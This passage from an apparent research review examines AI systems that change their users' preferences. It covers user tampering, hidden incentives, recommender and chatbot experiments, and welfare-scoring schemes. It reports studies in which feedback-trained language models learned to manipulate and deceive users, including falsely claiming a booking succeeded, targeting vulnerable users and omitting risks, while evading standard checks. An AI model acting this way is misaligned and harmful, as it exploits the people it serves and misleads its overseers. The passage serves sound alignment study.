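Kasirzadeh and Evans also explain the incentive with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from a system's decisions, through the facts they affect, to its reward. One route runs through the record of clicks, which a recommendation changes and which determines the reward. The diagram also needs a hidden variable for what each user cares about, because users with identical records can care about different things. Suppose two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appeared in the photographs. They will respond differently to an article about national politics.

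Adding this variable gives the system a second route to higher reward. A recommendation changes what the user cares about, which changes what they click on later, which changes the reward. Designers want the system to raise its reward by the direct route, but an algorithm that learns only from the reward cannot tell the two apart. Kasirzadeh and Evans call using the second route "user tampering".

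They distinguish it from reward tampering, in which a system raises its score by interfering with the rule that turns outcomes into reward, like a pupil altering marks in the teacher's book. A recommender that polarises its users changes how likely they are to click, but not the rule, under which a click still earns one point. Carroll and colleagues would call this change in the user a change in the reward function, because they use that term for the person's own evaluations.

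The distinction affects which remedies can work. Several proposed remedies for reward tampering assume that people's hidden preferences do not affect what the system observes. This assumption fails for a recommender, because the clicks it observes reflect those preferences. Without clicks, it would have nothing to learn from.

### Incentives that a system does not act on

A system with an incentive to change people may not do so, because it may be too weak to find the strategy or its training may never expose it to the benefits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) made this point in an earlier account of the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system's own behaviour causes in the data it receives. A program that predicts what people will click can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by making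 its audience easier to predict. It might change what users are interested in, or drive away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues don't regard all such shifts as bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well changes its own data because fewer drivers crash.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if it does pick it up. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". A learner may not pursue even a revealed incentive, for instance because it has had too little training. Many recommenders may be harmless because the incentive to change users is hidden from them, so Krueger and colleagues tested how easily a change in training could reveal it.

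In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. Then they added population-based training, a common technique that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate earned more in later rounds, so the procedure copied them.

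A simple Q-learning program also failed the test in three runs out of five, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time, even though it had no population and gave no weight to future rewards. The program usually repeated its last choice, so it tended to cooperate in the good rounds that earlier cooperation had produced, and it credited the benefit to its current choice.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site on which every article shown increases the reader's interest in its topic, so interests drift whatever the recommender does. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker learners did not find the strategy. A company that runs several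 recommenders at once and keeps the one with the best monthly figures is doing something similar to population-based training by hand, even if each recommender optimises only for the next click. The objection is therefore right about a given system at a given time, but it offers little assurance about later versions.

### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on such reactions, using other language models to play the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios.

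Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, to agree with political views however extreme, and to report that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed. In a version of the therapy scenario where only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from the information it had about them and gave the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

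Most of this exploits users' existing weaknesses without changing their preferences. In the scenario closest to the essays and clips, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who try it enjoy it and rate the chatbot more highly for the rest of the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this scenario is unrealistic.

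The experiments also do not test what the theorem implies about long horizons, because the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. They attribute this to the weakness of their training method, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for longer horizons improve. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) has since studied misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies manipulation in experiments with real people on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India.

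## What has been observed when systems influence people

Only experiments on people, not simulations, can show whether real systems change what their users want. Preferences also change for other reasons, so such an experiment needs a comparison group to show roughly how they would have developed without the system. Researchers also have to question participants again after they stop using the system, because a mood or a passing temptation may look like a change of preference during use. They also need a measure of preference other than clicks, which depend partly on what the system offers. One such measure is a choice between options that participants understand equally well.

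### How much answers vary without any persuasion

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how often people change their answers to a serious moral question when nobody is trying to influence them. They asked members of the public which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to five sessions within two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

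Response stability is the share of times a person gives their own most common answer to a repeated pair. Someone who sees a pair six times and chooses the same patient five times has a response stability of 83 per cent for that pair. On average, participants departed from their most common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less stable when each patient had several features in their favour.

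Model stability concerns the rule behind the answers. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, which estimated how much weight that person gave to each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict the person's choices for 10,000 new pairs, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

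If the two models agree on 90 per cent of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, model stability is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less.

A person can be stable by one measure and unstable by the other. Someone who always weighs the features the same way but finds close cases hard will have a stable model and changeable answers. When Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median of each measure, 147 were in the more stable half on both and 153 were in the less stable half on both. The other participants were mixed: 55 had changeable answers and stable models, and 49 had stable answers and changeable models.

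Some of the change looked like reasoning. Participants with steady answers came to rely more on the features that mattered most to them, as people might when working out what they think. But tired people also simplify, and Keswani and colleagues could not distinguish the two explanations from choices alone. Change among the 153 participants who were unstable on both measures looked more like noise. The weights in their models kept shifting, and they answered faster than the 55 whose answers varied while their models stayed stable. But shifting weights do not prove that someone's values have changed, because a model fitted to 60 partly random answers will have different weights each time.

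This instability made people harder to predict. Models each trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points.

A survey of users before and after a month with a chatbot would find many changed answers even if the chatbot had no effect. Averaging across the group removes most of the random variation but not a shared drift, such as everyone simplifying their answers with practice. Researchers need a comparison group to subtract that drift.

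### Switching a feed on and off

In 2023, the social media platform X let its users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people.

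About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. In this group, those who switched to the algorithm used X more than those who did not, and their political opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Among people who already had the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the two parties.

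Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference by the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. People who left the algorithmic feed kept following these accounts, so they still saw the posts. This may also be why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election found that switching off the algorithm had no effect on political attitudes. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) similarly argues that recommendations may already have shaped whom people follow before such an experiment starts, and that a temporary change to the feed does not undo this. People who have just left the algorithm are therefore a poor guide to the baseline, meaning how their preferences would have developed without it.

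The evidence that the effect lasts is indirect, because Gauthier and colleagues compared two groups rather than turning the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same people. One group had chosen to leave X's default feed before the experiment began. The result held after adjusting for age, education and other recorded differences, but people who reject a default may also react differently to what an algorithm shows them. If the effect does last, the cause may be that people still follow the activists' accounts and so still see their posts.

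The experiment also measured opinions, which combine beliefs and preferences. Its closest measure of preference was a ranking of policy areas by importance. But someone who reads about crime every day may come to believe there is more of it and rank it higher without any change in what they value.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether feeds could make people less hostile to their political opponents. They gave 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X a browser extension that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. One moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up and insulting ones down, and another added news from a range of reliable outlets. The experiment ran for six months around the 2024 American election.

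Taken together, the new rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 0 to 100 scale, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy for opponents, support for political violence, knowledge of the news or well-being. They surveyed people while the extension was still running, so they could not tell whether the change would outlast the new feeds. The index mostly measures feelings, but it also includes how comfortable people would be having friends from the other party, which is closer to a preference.

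Users of the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The ranking that added news produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation, 0.044 standard deviations, and the largest fall in reported experience, 0.068. A company that judged its feed by users' current satisfaction would probably reject that ranking, even if some users were later glad to feel less hostile.

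### A changed user or a changed estimate

People may watch more of something after a recommender shows it to them because they have come to like it more, or because the recommender has used their reactions to correct its estimate of a taste they already had.

Suppose someone always watches half of the celebrity clips they see and a fifth of all other clips. The system underestimates their interest in celebrities, so it shows only 10 celebrity clips in every 100. The user watches 5 of those and 18 of the others, or 23 in total. After a special promotion reveals the mistake, the system shows 30 celebrity clips in every 100, and the user watches 15 + 14 = 29 clips. Their viewing has risen by about a quarter, although they would still make the same choice about any given clip.

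Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that something like this happened on a large Chinese short-video platform. For about a week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign to get people to sleep, with short videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a randomly chosen group of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Each user therefore got at most one boosted video, while the average user is shown about 400 videos a day.

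Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the group with the boost spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app late at night than the comparison group, and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks later, its late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. However, the study measured only behaviour, and by the follow-up the platform was recommending different videos to the two groups.

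To separate the possible explanations, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that users play

The recommendations changed for weeks after the campaign. Kinds of video that celebrity fans already tended to see, such as games and anime, took up more of the feed, while books and cars took up less. This suggests the platform had revised its estimates of what these users liked.

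Users also played a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category. The increase was not clearly related to how close a category was to celebrity entertainment. Luo and colleagues think the system had become better at picking videos within each category. They say they cannot fully rule out that the celebrity videos made people more attached to the app, but they point out that the campaign had no effect on how long people watched live streams, which the short-video feed does not select.

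One detail fits their account less well. If the platform had discovered an unmet interest in celebrities, we would expect it to recommend many more videos about them. Yet in the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed rose by only 0.6 per cent of its usual level, while the share of games rose by 3.9 per cent.

A more direct test would show both groups the same videos, chosen without using anyone's viewing history. If the groups picked the same ones, the earlier difference probably came from the platform's estimates. If they picked different ones, the campaign had probably changed the users, although it might have changed their beliefs about the videos rather than their tastes.

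### Persuasion and the choice of a chatbot

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, for at least two months. This is a change in belief, and someone who stops believing a conspiracy theory may still want the same things as before.

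In a study by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, participants recalled an emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Shi and colleagues then assigned them a partner at random, regardless of their choice. After exchanging text messages for five minutes, participants chose which kind of partner they would want in future. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

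Most participants had wanted to talk to the AI from the start. Judging from the numbers in each group, about 68 per cent of the people who talked to an AI, and 62 per cent of those who talked to a person, had chosen the AI beforehand. The AI group's choices therefore hardly changed, while the other group moved a long way towards human partners, so the result is weak evidence that talking to a chatbot makes people want to talk to chatbots. This comparison is rough, because the earlier question was about that day's conversation and the later one about a future experience. Without a third group that talked to nobody, the experiment cannot show how much each kind of partner changed people's choices.

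Participants' beliefs changed too. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected, and people who talked to an AI found it more supportive than expected. Either discovery could change someone's choice of partner without changing what they want from one. Shi and colleagues asked about future choices immediately afterwards, so these results also don't show how long the effect lasts.

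A second experiment, which Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, lasted 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. Before and after the experiment, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and, separately, with a human. The results cover 981 people.

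| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose an AI, before → after | Would choose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People who discussed impersonal topics used the same chatbot just as often, so it is hard to attribute the change in the other groups to the passage of time or familiarity with ChatGPT. However, more people in the personal group were willing to choose an AI at the start. The differences between groups remained after Shi and colleagues adjusted for this, although the fall in choosing a human was not statistically significant for people who talked about anything they liked. Participants answered the final survey at the end of the month, and Shi and colleagues did not check whom they later confided in.

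In another study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked to chatbots in 12 sessions over three weeks. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. It is hard to tell whether the effect named in the title is a change in preferences. If talking to friends now takes more effort, that option has become worse, and someone who talks to friends less may still rank fully described outcomes as they did before.

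### Liking less and wanting more

The daily ratings a company collects may also differ from what people want in the long run. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) separated "liking", the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the desire to have it again. Addiction researchers use this distinction because people sometimes keep wanting things they enjoy less and less.

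Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a language model to create five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the first session, users rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because users had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones more.

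Wanting did not decline in the same way. At the end of the month, users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher than users of the cold ones on their intention to seek AI companionship. They also reported more sadness when conversations ended. For about 23 per cent of all participants, this sadness rose over the month while their enjoyment fell. The warm versions had no measurable effect on loneliness, depression or general well-being.

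The intention to seek companionship is closer to a preference than a click is, but it can also depend on beliefs. Users of the warm versions became more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious, and someone who believes this may expect more from an AI friend.

Kirk and colleagues measured these intentions at the end of the month of conversations, so their results do not show whether the effect would have lasted. In a separate trial, 1,506 people were randomly assigned to different versions of the chatbot for a single conversation. A month later they answered the same questions, including one about what they wanted, and there was no significant difference between the warm and cold versions. This is evidence against the idea that one short conversation with a friendly chatbot changes people permanently, but it is a weak test of what months of use might do.

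*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) looked at what people did after a longer period of use. Some participants talked to a companion chatbot every day, while a comparison group played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, compared with 40 of 65 who had kept playing the games. This is evidence against the fear that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming, though it concerns behaviour in a small group, and people may stop using something they still want.

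Kirk and colleagues' results are also relevant to advice that people approve of at first and later regret. Approval faded within weeks, but a user can find a chatbot less engaging without regretting anything it led them to do. To measure regret, researchers would have to record decisions people made on a chatbot's advice and ask months later whether they still stood by them. They would also need to ask people who made similar decisions without the chatbot, since many of them will have regrets too.

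A company would not have noticed the growing attachment from daily ratings. The warm versions' lead over the cold ones shrank, but they were still rated higher at the last session, so a company that added up the month's ratings would have chosen a warm version.

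## Scoring welfare when the person who scores it changes

Adding up the month's ratings is only one way to score how well the users did. Every outcome needs someone to judge it, and that can be the person as they were on some other day. The notation

u_s(x_t)

keeps the two dates apart. It stands for the utility that the person's preferences at time s give to the outcome at time t. Suppose the user in the essays-and-clips example watches a clip on day 1. Then u₁(x₁) is 4, because the user is still A that day, and u₁₀(x₁) is 9, because by day 10 they are B and look back on the clip with B's preferences.

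A time-indexed welfare measure states which s goes with each t. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for AI systems, and five of them differ only in this choice:

- Initial scoring: the sum of u₁(x_t), so the preferences at the start judge every step.
- Real-time scoring: the sum of u_t(x_t), so each step has its own judge.
- Final scoring: the sum of u_end(x_t), where "end" is the moment after the last step.
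- Baseline-path scoring: the sum of u_b(t)(x_t), where b(t) is the version the person would have been at time t without the system. If that is uncertain, the measure averages over the possible versions, weighted by their probabilities.
- Privileged scoring: the sum of u\*(x_t), where u\* is one set of preferences that the designer has picked as the right one.

The other three shorten the horizon, forbid influence, or require every version of the person to agree.

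The ten-day plans from the example score as follows:

| Plan | Initial | Real-time | Final | Baseline-path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten essays | 60 | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| Five essays, then five clips | 50 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Ten clips | 40 | 85 | 90 | 65 |

In the bottom row, baseline-path scoring gives 4 for each of the first five days, when the user would still have been A without the system, and 9 for each later day. The ten essays score highest under initial scoring, the mixed plan under baseline-path scoring, and the ten clips under the other two. Privileged scoring repeats the initial column if the designer privileges A and the final column if the designer privileges B. All the columns describe the same ten days and the same two sets of preferences, so a designer could not choose between them by learning more about the user.

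### Judging each moment by whoever lives it

The case for real-time scoring is that the person living through a moment is the one entitled to judge it. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) applies the same idea to whole lives, holding that it is irrelevant how someone would have felt about a life if they had not led it.

Real-time scoring judges each life by the preferences a person has while living it. Its weakness is that a system can raise the total by making people easier to please. Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* shows how this can override a person's current preferences. Paul, a struggling artist, rates lives from 0 for the worst he can imagine to 1 for the best. He gives his present life 0.8 and life as a successful banker, with a banker's tastes, 0.3. If he went to business school, he would acquire those tastes and then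 rate the banker's life 1. Real-time scoring would count this change as a rise in welfare from 0.8 to 1, but Paul, who has to choose a school now, sees a fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

The trouble arises because people care which preferences they have. It does not come from the way Paul's tastes would change, since Voorhoeve assumes that nobody would deceive or coerce him. Someone devoted to a friend or a cause also wants to stay devoted, and will take steps to make sure of it. Real-time scoring gives no weight to this wish, and whatever would help Paul remain an artist scores lower than whatever would turn him into a contented banker.

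Many changes of taste raise no such difficulty. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist, someone who cares only about pleasure, who wants to spend her birthday in a fish restaurant but prefers steak when the day comes. She always wants the meal she will enjoy more, so her earlier and later selves agree on how to judge the dinner.

Real-time scoring can also contradict a preference that every version of a person shares. In the case from Carroll and colleagues where each self would rather be left alone, this happened because the total added one self's points to another's. Bykvist reaches a similar clash without adding anything. Positive numbers here mean that the person favours a life, negative numbers that they dislike it, and zero that they are indifferent:

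| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

In Bykvist's example, a person could lead either of two lives and would prefer life 1 whichever one they led. But they would be indifferent to life 1 while leading it, whereas they would like life 2 while leading that. If a life is good for a person exactly when they favour it while leading it, then life 2 is good for this person and life 1 is not. Bykvist concludes that we should stop assuming that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for them. Carroll and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from their own case. They argue that if all versions of a person agree, a system should respect that judgement, and a measure that contradicts it is suspect.

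### When a satisfied desire does someone good

Philosophers of welfare have a parallel dispute about timing. According to desire satisfactionism, a person benefits when something they want comes about, even if they never find out. But people often want things at one time and get them at another. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, gives the example of Gary, who at 21 longs to live in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost interest, and at 30 his employer posts him there for two years. He doesn't mind going, but he no longer wants to. Does he benefit from getting what he used to want?

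Concurrentism is the view that a desire benefits someone only while they have both the desire and its object. It implies that Gary gains nothing, which Choo and several other philosophers find intuitive. In the notation above, only the terms u_t(x_t) count, as in real-time scoring, but a concurrentist need not add up the benefits over time or assume that two versions share a scale. Chris Heathwood has defended the view, and Ben Bradley thinks it the most plausible one for desire satisfactionists. Forrester's *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adds the condition that the person must be aware of getting what they want.

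The main rivals to concurrentism need an account of when Gary benefits. On Dale Dorsey's view, he benefits at 21, when he wanted to live in Japan but was years away from doing so. On a view that Eden Lin takes seriously, he benefits at 30, when he was in Japan and no longer cared. One reply is that Gary's wish was conditional, because he only ever wanted to live in Japan if he would still want to when the time came. That is probably true of most wishes about travel, but it is less plausible for ideals. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in future even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy, and Choo wants to look after his wife in old age whether or not he still wants to then. Someone who objects today to being happily manipulated next year also has an unconditional desire, and concurrentism is hardest to accept in such cases.

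Choo's own objection to concurrentism concerns desires about the past. At university Helen loved karaoke and didn't care how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well back then. If she did, Choo thinks this is good for her at fifty, but concurrentism implies that it doesn't benefit her at any age. Choo also argues that if his wife were unfaithful to him on the moon, it would be bad for him in Singapore, and that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. Bradley answers that we speak of being well off at a time but never at a place. Choo replies that when a benefit occurs is a separate question from whether a desire and its object can be far apart.

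The philosopher Atus Mariqueo-Russell also criticises simple concurrentism, arguing that it gives the wrong weight to fleeting desires, long-standing desires and desires whose strength varies. Mariqueo-Russell would make the value of satisfying a desire depend on its average strength and on how long the person has it. A craving that lasts for one evening of scrolling would then count for less than its strength at the time suggests.

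Choo concludes that desires about the present and the past count, but desires about the future do not. Applied to the user, this would ignore A's wish on day 1 about what happens on day 8, and count B's wish on day 8 about what happened on day 1. Choo's cases can be read as involving rational adults who form their desires under good conditions. A system that maximised such a score could wait until the outcomes have occurred and then get people to wish for what they have already had, a possibility Choo does not discuss.

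### Letting the last version decide

Final scoring goes further, because it lets the last version of a person judge everything. This is attractive because people learn, and often see more clearly afterwards what was good for them. But the system may also have shaped their final view, and no earlier version can object. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist took three steps to become worthwhile under real-time scoring, but takes only one under final scoring, because only the final Bob's opinion counts and he rates the exposure that changed him at 100.

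In the ten-day example, every plan leaves the user as B, so final scoring uses B's column. Over four days, the final scorer depends on the plan. Four essays leave the user as A, who scores them 24, and four clips leave the user as B, who scores them 36. Final scoring therefore ranks the clips higher, although A would have scored them only 16.

### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Under initial scoring, a system gains nothing by changing a person's preferences, because later preferences don't affect the score. But the system then follows the person's initial preferences for as long as it runs. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the best policy is to feed him conspiracy theories forever, and to turn him into a conspiracy theorist again if he happens to return to his natural state. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They point out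 that recording his preferences again each month may not help, because Bob the conspiracy theorist will ask for more conspiracy theories.

They also describe a cooking game in which a robot and a human player make soup. Each soup takes three onions and one plate. The player starts out enjoying only carrying plates, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do more often. Under real-time or final scoring, the robot has a reason to block the plates until the player gives in and carries onions, since each soup offers three chances to enjoy carrying an onion and only one to enjoy carrying a plate. Under initial scoring, the robot has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding one would help the team, because the player might come to enjoy it.

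Voorhoeve's example of Paul, an artist who becomes a banker, shows why locking in a person's first preferences is objectionable even when those preferences were good. If Paul could go back to being an artist, that would be an improvement by his original preferences. But he now thinks he has the best life possible, so using those preferences would mean judging him by values he no longer holds. Weighting each set of preferences by how long he has it is a compromise that keeps some of both problems.

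Initial scoring can also reward a system for changing someone's preferences into ones that make the person miserable. Derek, the would-be poet, scores a life of poetry highly at first, so the best policy by his initial preferences is to encourage him to start and keep encouraging him. Once he is a poet, he rates every further step at −10. The best policy is still to encourage him, and would be even if he rated each step at −1,000, because the score uses only his initial preferences.

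This went wrong because Derek wanted a certain life, and living it changes what he wants. Carroll and colleagues give a second, admittedly less plausible, example. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An assistant can get him to two by frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three. Judged by his initial preferences, this is an improvement, because he now drinks exactly the amount he wanted. But Charlie is now anxious and disappointed, and rates his situation at −5, whereas before he would have rated it at −1.

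Under real-time scoring, the best policy leaves Derek alone. Under final scoring, it encourages him to keep writing poetry until the last step, then stops. This makes sense if his old ambition returns once he gives up poetry, because he then approves of all the years he hated at the time.

### Using the path not taken

Baseline-path scoring is meant to avoid both lock-in and the reward for turning the person into a generous judge. It scores welfare at each point in time by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. The result seems sensible in the ten-day example, where the system recommends essays for as long as the user would have been A and clips after that.

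The measure doesn't help Derek, however. Without the assistant he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so he is his ambitious self at every step of the baseline path, and the best policy is again to make him a poet. The measure also doesn't reward a system for helping people improve on the preferences they would otherwise have had, which may be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Somebody also has to decide what "without the system" means. Carroll and colleagues mention social media studies that compared a platform's recommendations with a chronological feed, random recommendations and no platform at all, and a user might become B on a different day in each case.

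Under privileged scoring, the designer avoids this question by deciding which preferences are the right ones. Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this if the designer chooses correctly, but they doubt that anyone could do so for a system that deals with many people in many situations. Privileged scoring also doesn't guarantee that people will end up with the privileged preferences. For example, a designer who privileged Derek's ambition would still turn him into someone who lacked it.

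Voorhoeve responds to these difficulties by measuring welfare with a list of goods instead of preferences. The list would contain goods that people with different values can all recognise, such as health, leisure, success in one's main endeavours, and the means to keep or develop the preferences one wants. Paul the artist and Paul the banker could both accept such a list. The usual objection is that one list with one set of weights can't reflect each person's own view of their good. Voorhoeve replies that once preferences change, no measure based on them can fully do so either.

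### What existing training methods resemble

Designers seldom choose among these measures deliberately. Carroll and colleagues argue that they choose one implicitly when they decide how to collect feedback. Recommenders that maximise clicks come close to real-time scoring, as would a chatbot trained to get as many thumbs-ups as possible over a conversation, with one vote per reply.

Initial scoring resembles a method in which designers first learn a model of what someone wants, then train the system to maximise that model's score over a long interaction. If a therapy chatbot trained this way learned at the outset that its user endorsed an unhealthy habit of thought, it would keep encouraging the habit even if the user was about to start questioning it.

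Final scoring resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train most chatbots. People compare finished responses, and training favours the kind they prefer. By the time annotators finish reading a response, it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such models flatter people, sound more authoritative than they should, or leave out inconvenient information.

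These matches are loose, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. The last one treats every word or fragment of a word as a separate step, and supposes that annotators return to the same frame of mind before each new response. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same procedure looks more like maximising with a horizon of one. The annotators are also usually not the people who will use the system, so training gives the model an incentive to influence the annotators rather than the users. The comparison assumes that the system can infer a person's state of mind from the available data, that everyone's preferences change by the same rules, and that training covers all the relevant cases. Where these assumptions fail, the system learns a blend of many people's judgements at many moments, which amounts to privileged scoring by a set of preferences that no actual person may hold.

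### Putting two versions on one scale

Real-time scoring adds A's points to B's, so the best plan depends on how large B's points are relative to A's. Suppose we multiply all of B's numbers by a positive number k. B's choices stay the same, so we can't use them to decide what k should be. But ten clips now score 4 + 81k, and five essays followed by five clips score 30 + 45k. The ten clips win only if 36k is more than 26, so k must exceed 13/18, or about 0.72. Below that, the best plan no longer turns the user into B as soon as possible.

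The other measures avoid this problem in this example. Initial and final scoring each use the numbers of only one version of the person. Baseline-path scoring uses both versions' numbers, but the system can't affect which version judges which day, so the mixed plan scores highest for any positive k.

The zero point of B's scale matters as well. If we subtract 3 from each of B's numbers, B still makes the same choices. But B judges nine of the days in the ten-clip plan, so its total falls from 85 to 58. The mixed plan has only five such days, so its total falls from 75 to 60, and it now wins. Pettigrew explains that this doesn't happen when a government weighs the interests of a fixed group of citizens, because moving one person's zero changes every option's total by the same amount. When a choice determines which versions of a person will exist, and for how long, we have to fix both the unit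 and the zero.

Pettigrew reviews several ways to put A's and B's scores on one scale. The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy. Someone who can imagine being A with an essay and being B with a clip could say which they would rather be, and what gamble between the best and worst of these positions they would accept in place of one in the middle. Their answers would provide the common scale. This assumes that they can imagine each position accurately. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this in the cases that matter most, such as imagining the concerns of the parent they might become, and the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that they can't.

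The zero-one rule gives each version's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1. For the user, the ten clips would then score 9 and the mixed plan 10, so the incentive to hurry the change disappears. This happens because the rule makes A's preference for essays, a gap of 2 points, equal in size to B's gap of 8. The rule doesn't always remove the incentive. Voorhoeve's numbers for Paul use the same kind of scale, but Paul still scores higher as a banker because a banker's best outcome is easier for him to reach.

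Pettigrew objects that the rule makes utility depend on what people happen to imagine. Michael keeps thinking of ever more horrible tortures. Each becomes the new 0 on his utility scale, so his utility for a lemon ice cream goes up, although nothing about the ice cream or his liking for it has changed.

Another approach is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both versions of the person, and use them to line up the scales. The philosopher Jacob Ross suggested this for comparing moral theories. The example contains one such outcome, since A and B both give 4.5 to a day with no recommendation, but the method needs a second, and even one may be hard to justify. Aneri, who may join the police, might say that she will value chocolate ice cream just as much afterwards. Pettigrew replies that she would then be eating it as a police officer, a life she will have come to value more,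 so the value of the complete outcome has changed.

With everything else in her life equal, chocolate may remain better than vanilla by the same amount. That difference would fix the unit of the scale but not its zero, so it is not enough here.

In Pettigrew's own solution, people compare a change over time with a difference at one time. Suppose A rated a good film at 7 and a dull one at 2. The user, now B, reports that clips have risen in their estimation by as much as the gap they used to feel between those films. That gap is 5 points, so a clip goes from 4 on A's scale to 9 on B's. If they also report that essays have fallen by the same amount, an essay goes from 6 to 1, and the two reports together fix B's whole scale. This method doesn't require measuring the absolute strength of a desire, but the user must remember accurately how strongly they used to feel.

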